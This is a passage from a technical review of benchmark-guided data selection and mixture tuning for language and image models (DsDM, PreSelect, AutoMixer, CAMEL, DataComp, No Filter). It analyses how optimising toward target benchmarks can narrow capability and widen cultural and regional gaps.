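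They concede that this process could gradually overfit the data to the held-in benchmarks. In their view it is a necessary compromise, because a team without a reliable proxy could not guide the construction of a dataset at all, and the held-out benchmarks provide the check. They trained nine models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on the final 260,000 examples. Averaging their results over the nine models gives these gains compared with the same models before training:

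| Benchmark | Role | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Redux (exams) | Held-in | 24.1 |
| MCLM: MATH problems | Held-in | 24.6 |
| MCLM: AIME problems | Held-in | 24.5 |
| HAE-RAE Bench (language and culture) | Held-in | 13.2 |
| KSM (competition mathematics) | Held-out | 31.1 |
| KMMLU-Hard (difficult exam questions) | Held-out | 22.0 |
| CLIcK (general knowledge of Korea) | Held-out | 10.2 |
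| KMMLU-Pro (professional licences) | Held-out | 10.1 |
| KoBALT-700 (linguistics) | Held-out | 7.7 |

The average gain was 21.6 points on the held-in benchmarks and 16.2 on the held-out ones. Overfitting may explain the gap, but Son and colleagues point out that the held-out tests are also harder. Subject matter also seems to explain a good deal, since gains in both groups were large in mathematics and small in language and culture. The two held-out tests with the largest gains closely resemble held-in ones. KMMLU-Hard and KMMLU-Redux both draw from the same parent benchmark, and KSM and MCLM both consist of competition mathematics.

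The averages hide some losses. The 35-billion-parameter model, which was the strongest before training, fell from 84.0% to 78.9% on HAE-RAE Bench and from 76.6% to 70.9% on CLIcK, both tests of Korean knowledge and culture. The team had been monitoring one of these benchmarks. The paper's results table includes these declines, but its discussion mentions only two smaller ones, each of less than two points.

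The study shows that a dataset refined with benchmark feedback can be useful well beyond the benchmarks that guided it. It can't show how much the feedback reduced performance on other tasks, if at all, because it compares against models that had not received this training. Measuring that effect would require a second dataset of similar size, built from the same sources without the held-in scores.

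Besides exams, science and code, the researchers had collected everyday questions from Korean web forums. When they increased the number of everyday examples from 20,000 to 100,000 and kept the rest of the mixture fixed, scores on the held-in benchmarks fell. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's MCLM score dropped from 48.8% to 40.3%. They therefore left everyday questions out of the final data, though they acknowledge that the benchmarks' limited coverage may be partly responsible for the drop. The held-out benchmarks don't test everyday advice either, so if the final models became worse at it, neither set of scores would have shown the decline.

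## Predicting which data will raise a score, then optimising the prediction

Tuning a filter by hand is slow because every new version requires at least one training run. A surrogate model lets a team search with less compute. The team trains a limited number of small models, or examines existing ones, and fits a formula that predicts the benchmark score from the choice of training data. It can then use the formula to compare millions of choices and train a full-size model on only the most promising one.

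The predicted score is a proxy for the real score, which is itself a proxy for broad capability. Write *M̂* for the prediction and η for the surrogate error, the amount by which it misses the real score *M*. Since *M* = *G* + ξ,

*M̂* = *G* + ξ + η.

A team can measure η by training a model on the chosen data and running the target benchmarks, but learning about the discrepancy ξ requires benchmarks outside the target suite. More trial runs reduce η but not ξ, and a better surrogate can make narrowness worse. If a team could predict science exam scores perfectly, it would find the dataset that raises them most, regardless of its effect on contract reading. This is true whether a person, a formula or an AI agent does the search.

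### DsDM: an estimated effect for every piece of text

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, treated data selection as an optimisation problem. Given a pool of text and room for *k* pieces of it, they wanted the subset

*S** = arg min *L*(*S*), over all subsets *S* with *k* members,

where *L*(*S*) is the average prediction error on the target tasks of a model trained on *S*. Their pool was C4, cut into 217 million chunks of 1,024 tokens, so training a model on every possible subset was out of the question.

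They replaced *L* with a datamodel, a surrogate that predicts how the choice of training data affects a model's error on a given test question. Theirs is linear. For question *x*,

*L̂*ₓ(*S*) = Σ θₓᵢ, summed over the chunks *i* in *S*,

so chunk *i* changes the error by the same amount, θₓᵢ, regardless of what else is in the training set. They estimated these effects from the gradients of four models with 125 million parameters. (A gradient shows how training on a chunk would shift each parameter.) With a linear formula, the best subset is easy to find. They averaged each chunk's effect over the target questions, sorted the chunks, and kept the *k* with the lowest values.

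Treating effects as fixed is a strong simplification, since the ten-thousandth explanation of photosynthesis gets the same credit as if it were the first. In *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, which scores a text by how much more likely it becomes after a small model has trained on the target tasks. Because the method scores texts one at a time, it does not reward variety. They expect the problem to be limited in practice if the pool contains no duplicates and the selection is large. They also explain that such methods predict likelihood instead of accuracy because accuracy is hard to optimise directly.

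In DsDM, Engstrom and colleagues first selected data separately for four tasks, including SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and Jeopardy (trivia). Models with 125 million parameters trained on these selections did at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the computation. Results also improved as the selection became stricter, which suggests that DsDM predicted well which chunks would be more useful. Two methods that selected data by textual similarity often did no better than random selection.

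The chunks DsDM chose often looked unhelpful. Those for SQuAD included an advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary entry followed by a long run of nearly identical sentences. Some of the lowest-ranked chunks contained questions and answers, yet training on the lowest-ranked chunks was worse than training on random ones.

The team then targeted SQuAD, Jeopardy and Lambada together and tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on 15 other benchmarks, three in each of five categories. These averages, in percent, follow from the published scores:

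| Category | Random data | DsDM | Random data, twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| All 15 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

Engstrom and colleagues describe the result as a compute multiplier of two, and DsDM's overall average did match that of training with twice the compute. But essentially all of the gain was in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories that SQuAD and Jeopardy represent. In the other three categories, DsDM was about level with random selection, and its HellaSwag score was 2.6 points lower. Doubling the compute also improved language understanding and commonsense reasoning, so the two approaches produced models with different strengths.

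In experiments with 760-million-parameter models, selecting data to target Lambada alone led to worse world knowledge than selecting data at random. Targeting all three tasks gave the best overall result.

### PreSelect: text that stronger models predict better

PreSelect, introduced by Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Predictive Data Selection*, estimates the value of text without training any large models. They started from a finding that a language model's prediction error on some kinds of text is closely related to its benchmark scores. They hypothesised that text is also good to learn from if models' prediction errors on it show which models are better.

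To score a document, they arrange *N* existing models from the lowest benchmark average to the highest and measure each model's error *C* on the document, in bits per character. The document's predictive strength is

*s*(*d*) = (number of pairs *i* < *j* with *C*ᵢ > *C*ⱼ) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2),

the share of pairs in which the model with the better benchmark average also predicts the document better. They used six of Meta's Llama models, which form 15 pairs. A document that puts 14 pairs in the right order scores 0.93. They scored 900,000 documents from 3,000 websites, trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the best and as many of the worst, and used it to filter the rest of the pool.

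Benchmarks affect PreSelect's filter only through one ranking of six models by their average score on 12 benchmarks. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, so the ranking contains less than ten bits of information, far too little to steer the filter towards particular questions. Within each generation of Llama, the ranking follows model size. Many other broad benchmark suites would probably have produced a similar order, so PreSelect's target is much less specific than DsDM's.

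The method's weak point is that it infers cause from correlation. Strong models may predict a document well without having become strong by training on similar documents. This failure is the causal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Only training a model on the selected text can settle the question, and the results were good. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens selected by PreSelect averaged 40.3% on 15 tasks, compared with 38.8% for DCLM-Baseline's filter and 37.2% for random selection. With three billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the averages were 45.6%, 44.8% and 43.0%. At both sizes, the model trained on PreSelect's data also predicted mathematical text and computer code better than the one trained on random data.

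Compared with random selection, PreSelect slightly lowered some scores at both model sizes. The smaller model's PIQA score fell from 69.2% to 67.7% and its HellaSwag score from 40.0% to 38.9%. The larger model's HellaSwag score rose, but its PIQA score fell by one point and its score on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, fell by two. The headline claim of a tenfold reduction in computation is based on an average across seven tasks, on which the smaller model scored 33.4% after 30 billion selected tokens and 31.3% after 300 billion random ones. On Lambada, however, it scored only 23.5% after the selected tokens, compared with 27.6% after the longer training on random data.

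The classifier's vocabulary suggests a surrogate error that none of these tests would detect. The words that lower a page's score most include "COVID-19", "coronavirus" and "2020". Shum and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason is that Llama 2 models were trained on more recent text than Llama 1 models. A small Llama 2 model may therefore predict pages about the pandemic better than a larger Llama 1 model with a higher benchmark average. Such pages would get a low score because of their date, even if they were well written and informative.

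The PreSelect team also made design choices by looking at results. In early trials they ranked models from several families, and the selected data did no better than random data. They attributed this to noise from differences in how models respond to the wording of a benchmark prompt, so they kept only the Llama models. PreSelect uses little benchmark information when it runs, but the choice of models was implicitly targeted at the benchmarks.

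### Selecting text by the neurons it activates

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (April 2026) also uses an existing language model to judge text, but examines the model's internal computations. The paper defines a neuron as one column of weights in a layer. If *h* is the layer's input and *w*ₖ the neuron's weights, the neuron's impact is |*h* · *w*ₖ|, the size of its contribution to the layer's output. For each text, the researchers recorded the 20 or 30 neurons with the greatest impact in every layer. This list is the text's neuron-activated graph. They ranked web documents by how many neurons their graphs shared, on average, with those of benchmark examples.

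This is closer to BETR's similarity ranking than to a formula for scores. The unstated prediction is that documents which activate the same neurons as a benchmark will teach a model to do well on it. To test it, the researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, keeping the top 20% of the pool. They targeted six benchmarks, one at a time and then all together:

| Selection | One target per model | All six targets |
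|---|---|---|
| Neuron-activated graph | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| BETR | 48.8% | 44.4% |

Random selection averaged 44.9% and FineWeb-Edu's classifier 47.4%. The single-target figures combine the results of six specialised models, each tested only on its own target, so they don't describe any one model. All six benchmarks were also targets in the other experiment, so the paper has no results for untargeted tasks. Its gains show that the surrogate error is small enough for the method to work, but provide no evidence about the discrepancy.

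When BETR targeted all six benchmarks together, it scored below random selection on four of them, which is a failure of prediction. The researchers had given each target an equal share of the budget and merged the selections, so they kept only about 3% of the pool per target. In a separate test on HellaSwag, BETR got slightly worse as filtering became stricter. The neuron method, by contrast, improved from 60.6% to 62.3% when the researchers kept 5% of the pool instead of 20%.

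In another experiment, researchers switched off fewer than 30 neurons in a trained model, chosen because they reacted differently to HellaSwag questions than to random text. The model's HellaSwag score fell by 14 points, and its TriviaQA score fell from 36.3% to 2.0%. These neurons are evidently not specific to HellaSwag. Selecting documents that activate them might therefore help with other tasks too, though nobody tested this on a model trained for HellaSwag.

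### Tuning the mixture of sources

Developers usually assemble training data from many sources, such as web pages, code, textbooks and generated exercises. They can choose what share of the tokens comes from each source instead of judging each document. With 50 sources, a mixture is a list of 50 non-negative weights that add up to one. The developers train small models on different mixtures, fit a surrogate model that predicts scores from the weights, and search for the weights with the best predicted score.

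Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind called AutoMixer. Poolside used it in May 2026 for Laguna XS.2, a model for programming tasks with 33.4 billion parameters, about three billion of which are active for each token. For a round of experiments, the company trained about 60 models of roughly half a billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. The mixtures combined more than 50 groups of data and were random variations on a hand-designed prior mixture *x*₀. From the results, Poolside fitted a separate non-linear surrogate *f*ⱼ for each of five abilities: coding, mathematical reasoning, science and technical knowledge, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge. It then chose the mixture *x* that minimised

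−Σ *w*ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) + λ *D*(*x* ‖ *x*₀),

where the weights *w*ⱼ express how much each ability matters, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior mixture, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. A separate limit capped the total change in the sources' shares.

To check the prediction, Poolside trained a three-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. These are the changes compared with the hand-designed mixture:

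| Group | Relative change in score |
|---|---|
| Coding targets | HumanEval+ +43%, MBPP+ +15%, Crux-I +54%, Crux-O +48%, MultiPL-E +27% |
| Other targets | GSM8K +41%, MATH +25%, MMLU +5% |
| Held out | LiveCodeBench +39%, APTBench-4k +35%, BigCodeBench +16% |
| Commonsense | ARC-Challenge −6.8%, WinoGrande −1.4%, HellaSwag −1.3%, PIQA −0.9% |

Every target score rose, so the mixture chosen using the surrogates also worked at six times the model size and 25 times the amount of text. The losses are smaller, but they are hard to compare with the gains because the changes are relative. If the ARC-Challenge score started at 50%, a relative fall of 6.8% would bring it to 46.6%. Guessing gives about 25% on that test, so the model would have lost almost a seventh of its margin over chance.

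Poolside calls the losses unsurprising given the objectives it chose, which seems fair. Commonsense reasoning had its own surrogate, so the system could in principle predict that a mixture would weaken it and still choose that mixture for better code. This may be the right choice for a company building a programming assistant. The losses matter more to someone who takes the improved target scores, which include MMLU, as a sign that the model is better at everything.

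### What a held-out benchmark can prove

Poolside says the held-out gains suggest that its optimisation "generalizes meaningfully". The relative gains average 37% on the five coding targets and 30% on the three held-out benchmarks, so most of the improvement carried over. But LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench are programming tests, and APTBench covers skills that AI agents need for work such as software engineering. All three are near held-out tests, meaning they require much the same skills as the targets. The gains on them show that the new mixture did more than teach the quirks of HumanEval+ or MBPP+, but these tests don't measure whether more code in the training data has weakened the model's grasp of everyday situations.

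Only a far held-out test, one that requires different skills from the targets, can check that. The commonsense benchmarks are the closest to such a test in Poolside's experiment, and scores on all of them fell.

Deciding whether a held-out test is too close to the target takes judgement. Engstrom and colleagues planned to hold out Jeopardy's "Word Origins" questions as a test while targeting the rest of Jeopardy, but dropped the idea because they considered those questions too close to the target. A test can also be so far from the training data that no reasonable selection would affect it, in which case an unchanged score means little. DsDM's symbolic tasks may be an example, since even the model with twice the computation averaged only 7%.

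A method called CAMEL had a broader target and a more varied set of held-out tests. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, optimised the last 20 billion tokens of training, divided among English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge sources. At each of several model sizes, they started from a default mixture and made ten variants by raising or lowering one source's share by 20%. They then fitted a formula for the prediction error,

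*L*(*r*, *N*) = *C* + Σ *K*ᵢ / (*u*ᵢ(*r*)^αᵢ *N*^βᵢ),

where *r* is the mixture, *N* the model size, and *u*ᵢ(*r*) the share of the mixture that consists of content type *i*. The types are hidden categories that the fitting procedure estimates, because a source labelled "knowledge" may also teach reasoning. *C*, *K*ᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ are fitted constants. The formula comes from treating a model's capacity as a limited resource that training divides among the types. A second, S-shaped formula converts prediction errors on more than 200 collections of text into benchmark accuracy.

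This second formula has more than 80 coefficients, but Li, Gu and Zhang fitted it to only 80 saved models. It accurately predicted the benchmark scores of 20 other saved models, but a single training run can supply several saved models, so some of the 20 may have come from the same runs as some of the 80. As a better test, they trained a 55-billion-parameter model, with 1.2 billion parameters active for each token, on the recommended mixture. It reached a weighted average of 53.2% on seven target benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the best of many hand-designed mixtures and 52.6% for the best rival formula.

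CAMEL's lead over the hand-designed mixture is fairly convincing, because all seven scores improved. Its lead over the rival formula is not convincing, because it comes mostly from HumanEval, where CAMEL scored three points higher. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so three points is a difference of five problems.

CAMEL also had the highest average on seven benchmarks that were not part of the objective. Most of them have a close relative among the targets:

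| Held-out benchmark | Related target | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | School science questions from one collection |
| CMMLU | C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese |
| MGSM | GSM8K | The same kind of problem, translated from GSM8K |
| CMATH | GSM8K | Primary-school word problems |
| MBPP | HumanEval | Short Python programs |
| HellaSwag | None close | – |
| TriviaQA | None close | – |

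The result is still better evidence of breadth than Poolside's three coding tests, since CAMEL was competitive on all seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA. This is probably because its balanced objective already covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and Chinese. Similarly, in the BETR experiments, selection for 39 varied tasks carried over to the Core benchmarks. However, CAMEL also differs from Poolside's study in that it changed only the final stage of training, when a model has already learned a great deal from other text, so a skewed mixture could do less damage.

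### How a penalty limits overoptimisation

The penalty in Poolside's objective keeps the search close to mixtures that the company has tried, which helps mainly against surrogate error. Sixty training runs are not many for estimating the effects of more than 50 groups of data, so some groups will look better than they are. Without the penalty, the optimiser would put most of the tokens into the groups that the formula overestimated most, and the formula is least reliable for such extreme mixtures.

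For a linear surrogate, it is possible to calculate exactly what the penalty does. If *s*ᵢ is the predicted benefit of source *i*, the best mixture is

*x*ᵢ = *x*₀ᵢ e^(*s*ᵢ/λ) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the shares add up to one. Suppose a prior mixture has 40% code, 50% web pages and 10% stories, with predicted benefits of 1, 0 and −1 for a coding objective. Ignoring any separate limit on the total change, the results are:

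| Penalty λ | Code | Web pages | Stories | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 0.05 nats |
| 1 | 67% | 31% | 2% | 0.16 nats |
| 0.5 | 85% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.45 nats |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 nats |

The penalty also limits the effect of an error in a predicted benefit. Overestimating one source's benefit by λ multiplies its share, relative to the other sources, by about 2.7. The same error has a smaller effect when the penalty is stronger.

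CAMEL's optimisation problem has no such penalty, even though its formula assumes that the shares of the content types vary only mildly and its trial mixtures all stayed close to the default. The final training run is therefore an especially important check.

Choosing among sources instead of documents also restrains the optimisation. A filter that keeps the top 10% of a pool of documents diverges from the pool by 2.3 nats, several times the divergence in any row of the table. It can also pick out the few pages that happen to match a benchmark. A mixture of sources includes each source's ordinary pages along with its exceptional ones, so a single page with an extreme discrepancy hardly affects the result. This protection fails when a whole source shares the same bias. For example, if every document in a collection of generated exercises follows the format of a coding test, averaging over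 the collection does not remove the discrepancy.

Neither restraint distinguishes useful changes from harmful ones. The divergence depends only on each source's share of the tokens, but a model may learn something from a small source that it learns from no other. Removing a source that makes up a share *p* of the mixture, and scaling up the rest, gives a divergence of only −ln(1 − *p*) nats from the original mixture. Books account for 0.7% of the final Laguna mixture, so dropping them would give a divergence of 0.007 nats. The exponential formula never sets a share to exactly zero, but it can come close, as it does for the stories in the example.

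A penalty for moving away from the prior mixture also preserves any flaws in that mixture and its sources. Before AutoMixer set any weights, Poolside had ranked web pages by quality and used knowledge benchmark scores to help decide how to remove duplicates, and the penalty can't undo those choices.

The best mixture can also depend on model size. Li, Gu and Zhang found that as models got larger, the best share of knowledge data grew and the best shares of mathematics and code shrank. When they optimised the mixture on small models and used it unchanged for the large one, the target average was 51.4%, compared with 53.2% for CAMEL. A penalty based on the prior mixture doesn't correct for this, because the surrogate's predictions may be accurate for small models but wrong for the large one.

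A more direct safeguard would be to require that the predicted commonsense score not fall below its value for the prior mixture. Poolside already had a surrogate for commonsense reasoning. This requirement would be a version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold neglected attributes constant. But the commonsense benchmarks would then help determine the mixture, so the company would need different tests to find out what else had changed.

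## Image and caption filters judged by ImageNet and COCO

Developers of image models also filter web data and judge the filters by benchmark scores. Their raw material is pairs of an image and a caption, usually the description that a web page stores alongside the picture. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes each image's list more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. In SigLIP, Google's version, the loss for one image and one caption is

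log(1 + e^(*z*(*b* − *ts*))),

where *s* is their cosine similarity, *z* is 1 if they belong together and −1 if they don't, and *t* and *b* are learned constants. The trained model can then classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and choosing the closest. This is zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

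The usual tests are ImageNet, in which the model sorts 50,000 pictures into 1,000 classes, and COCO, in which it finds the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Both take little compute to run, and ImageNet accuracy seemed to indicate how well a model would do on many other tasks. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on many datasets and found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average over 38 tasks. But the correlation with some individual tasks was much weaker, or even negative. Another weakness is that the pictures in ImageNet and COCO come mostly from a few Western countries.

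### Keeping pictures that resemble ImageNet

DataComp was the forerunner of Li and colleagues' text testbed and works the same way, but it uses a pool of up to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs to train CLIP models instead of language models. One of the filters that Gadre and colleagues tried explicitly targets ImageNet. They discarded pairs whose captions were very short or not in English, then used CLIP's image encoder to sort the remaining images into 100,000 clusters. They found the cluster nearest to each image in ImageNet's training set and kept only the pairs in those clusters.

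A second filter kept English captions that mention an ImageNet class. Others used the CLIP score instead of ImageNet. This score is the similarity between a picture and its caption, as computed by an existing CLIP model. Some of the results with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs follow, in percent. The retrieval column averages COCO and two similar tests.

| Filter | ImageNet | Retrieval | All 38 tasks |
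|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| English, caption length and image size | 51.6 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| Caption mentions an ImageNet class | 56.1 | 35.2 | 46.6 |
| Picture resembles ImageNet | 57.2 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| English and a CLIP score above 0.28 | 55.3 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 57.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Resembles ImageNet and top 30% by CLIP score | 63.1 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

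The filter for pictures like ImageNet's scored 1.9 points higher on ImageNet than the filter for English captions with a high CLIP score, but 2.5 points lower on the full suite. Targeting ImageNet may not be the cause of this reversal. The unfiltered pool contains pairs such as a photo of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". An image-only filter keeps these pairs, while filtering by CLIP score removes many of them. Combining the two filters gave the best results in every column, so choosing pictures for ImageNet was useful once the captions were clean.

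The filter for captions that mention an ImageNet class raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 points over no filtering but lowered retrieval by almost seven. This may be because retrieval depends on captions that describe a whole scene, while a caption can pass this filter by naming one object. The evidence is thin because the loss did not appear with smaller pools.

With the full pool, the combined filter kept 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on them scored 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's CLIP for the same training computation. The average over 38 tasks rose from 62.1% without filtering to 66.3%. By that measure, explicitly targeting a benchmark improved performance well beyond that benchmark. But on Dollar Street, a task in the suite that uses photos of household objects from homes around the world, the models that did better overall had a larger gap between their average accuracy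 and their accuracy for the poorest homes.

### What English captions leave out

Most of the filters in the table begin by removing captions in other languages. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, a study from Google DeepMind, measured what this step does. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of the same web collection. One contained only pairs with English captions, another contained pairs in all languages, and the last contained those same pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each version, starting from different random seeds. The average scores, in percent, were:

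| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, picture to caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, caption to picture | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |
| World landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE (everyday objects from six regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

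All seven differences between the English-only and translated versions are statistically significant. A team that looked only at ImageNet and COCO would choose the English data. Its model would also mistake the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, one of the errors that Pouget and colleagues show.

On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest group of homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With the translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for pictures from Africa and South America and fell for those from Europe and North America, so some of the change is a shift in accuracy from some regions to others.

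The model trained on untranslated data scored little higher than the English-only model on Dollar Street and GeoDE, probably because those tests use English class names and a multilingual model is trained on less English. To set language aside, the researchers also tested the image encoder alone. They trained a simple classifier on up to 25 labelled pictures from each country to predict, from the encoder's output, where other pictures came from. On GeoDE it was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only encoder, 37.1% with the global one and 36.5% with the translated one. The English-only encoder had therefore lost, or never learned, many visual details that distinguish one place from another.

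This doesn't prove that ImageNet caused the filtering. The rule selects by language and uses no benchmark pictures or scores. A developer might adopt it because the intended users write in English, and the study doesn't trace why any particular team did so. At most, the English filter is a case of implicit targeting by a whole field, in which teams kept filtering this way because their models did well on the standard benchmarks. They did well because the filter and the benchmarks share a bias, since pictures with English captions and pictures in ImageNet both come disproportionately from the West. The comparison is also confounded because the English pairs are a subset of the global ones, so the English-only models were trained on fewer distinct pictures, as well as on pictures from less of the world.

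The trade-off is compatible with the correlation of 0.99 in DataComp. DataComp's datasets ranged from very poor to very good, and better data generally raised most scores together. Pouget and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and varied the languages. Across more than 40 of their models, Western-oriented scores and scores on the more diverse tests tended to move in opposite directions. A benchmark can therefore be excellent for telling clean data from dirty data but still mislead someone choosing between English and global data.

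The pattern persisted after quality filtering. In a smaller experiment, with one billion pairs per model, the researchers first discarded about 60% of the data because the pictures and captions matched poorly. The English-only model led the translated one by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 3.9 on COCO's picture-to-caption test, but trailed it by 2.5 on landmarks and 2.2 on Dollar Street.

A held-out test that sounds international may fail to detect the problem. XM3600 has 3,600 pictures from 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of model when they used its English captions or English translations of the other captions. They suspect that tourists took most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars. The test measures whether a model can read many languages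 rather than whether it can recognise what people in many places own, build and eat.

### Global data first, English last

Pouget and colleagues also looked for a way to keep the ImageNet score without giving up all the breadth. They trained on the translated global data for five-sixths of the run and on English pairs for the rest, then compared this with the opposite order and with mixing the data throughout:

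| Training | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Five-sixths global, then English | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| Five-sixths English, then global | 68.5% | 46.2% |
| Mixed throughout, five-sixths English | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Global only | 68.2% | 49.5% |

Finishing with a short stage of English data recovered essentially the whole ImageNet score and kept 2.1 of the 5.6 points that global data had added on landmarks. Finishing with global data gave about the same landmark score but lost nearly two points on ImageNet. The data used last strongly influences the final scores.

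The remedy is partial, since more than half of the landmark gain disappeared. Mixing did at least as well, but a developer who already has a global model can often get the effect with a final English stage of 50,000 steps. A new mixture requires training again from the beginning, which takes more than 12 times as much compute.

### A hundred billion pairs

A much larger collection might help if the problem is that a fixed budget forces choices. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, another study from Google DeepMind, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 billion pairs without filtering for quality or language. They compared the whole collection with random samples of one billion and ten billion. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so those trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times. The figures below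 are for the largest model and equal 100 minus the study's error rates.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, picture to caption | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Average of 15 Western-oriented tests | 72.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| World landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Dollar Street, predicting the location | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
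| Average of six cultural tests | 53.3 | 58.3 | 60.5 |

Going from 10 to 100 billion distinct image-caption pairs did not raise the average score on the Western benchmarks, but it added more than two points to the average on the cultural ones. A developer guided by ImageNet and COCO would stop collecting at 10 billion. Scores levelled off because of the limits of those tests, since the extra data was still improving the model in ways that could be measured with other tests. In Telugu, the language of 0.04% of the pages, the share of pictures matched to the right caption rose from 26.9% to 34.7%.

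Most of the average cultural gain comes from predicting where a picture was taken, which few users need, while naming objects and landmarks improved by little more than a point. Wang and colleagues report that disparities between groups shrank with more data, but on Dollar Street the largest model's gap between the richest and poorest homes fell only from 33.0 points to 32.1, and the middle-sized model's gap grew slightly. The extra pairs also did not consistently help when the researchers used the image encoders in a model that writes answers about pictures.

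The same study isolates the effect of a quality filter from that of language. Wang and colleagues used CLIP scores to select five billion English pairs, and took a random sample of English pairs of the same size for comparison. They evaluated a middle-sized model at several points in training:

| Pairs processed | Western: random | Western: filtered | Cultural: random | Cultural: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
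| 1 billion | 68.5 | 71.9 | 39.2 | 38.4 |
| 5 billion | 74.1 | 76.2 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| 10 billion | 75.4 | 77.2 | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| 20 billion | 75.4 | 78.0 | 47.7 | 44.8 |
| 30 billion | 76.8 | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.0 |

After one billion pairs, the filter raises scores on the Western tests by 3.4 points and lowers scores on the cultural ones by 0.8. After 30 billion, the gain is 1.1 points and the loss is 5.5. The trend is uneven, but it agrees with the results on text, where filtering helps most when computation is scarce. A short trial run, the usual way to choose a filter, would therefore have overstated the gain and missed most of the loss.

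Here too, the loss was mostly in predicting locations. Scores fell by an average of 9.2 points on the three location tests and 1.8 points on the three tests of objects and landmarks. The filtering model may give low scores to places and things that were rare in its training data, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A second filter, a classifier that the team trained on the raw multilingual data, improved object naming on Dollar Street by 2.3 points over the random English sample but cut landmark accuracy from 55.8% to 29.8%. A single "diversity" score would hide differences as large as those hidden by an ImageNet score.

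Wang and colleagues also increased the share of seven scarce languages, including Telugu and Swahili. Together these languages made up 0.8% of the full collection, and the researchers raised each to 1%. For the middle-sized model, average retrieval in those languages improved from 25.0% to 29.9%. The Western average fell by 0.7 points and the cultural average rose by 0.7.

### Larger models and other languages

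Later work suggests that the conflict between English and global data depends on model size. *Meta CLIP 2*, a 2025 paper from Meta, calls the loss of English performance in multilingual models the "curse of multilinguality" and describes how to avoid it. The accompanying slides, *MetaCLIP 2*, report a training set of five billion pairs, about two billion of them English. Models up to ViT-L/14 in size still did worse in English when other languages were added. At the next size, ViT-H/14, the model trained on worldwide data scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet than the one trained on English data alone. The team also had the model process 2.3 times as many pairs, so that other languages did not displace English ones. Avoiding the loss therefore takes more computation, as the fixed-budget account would predict. The SigLIP models in *No Filter* were smaller than either of these sizes.

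Pouget and colleagues studied only models that match pictures with text. For models that generate text about pictures, *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training in several languages did not lower accuracy in English and improved it in the other languages.

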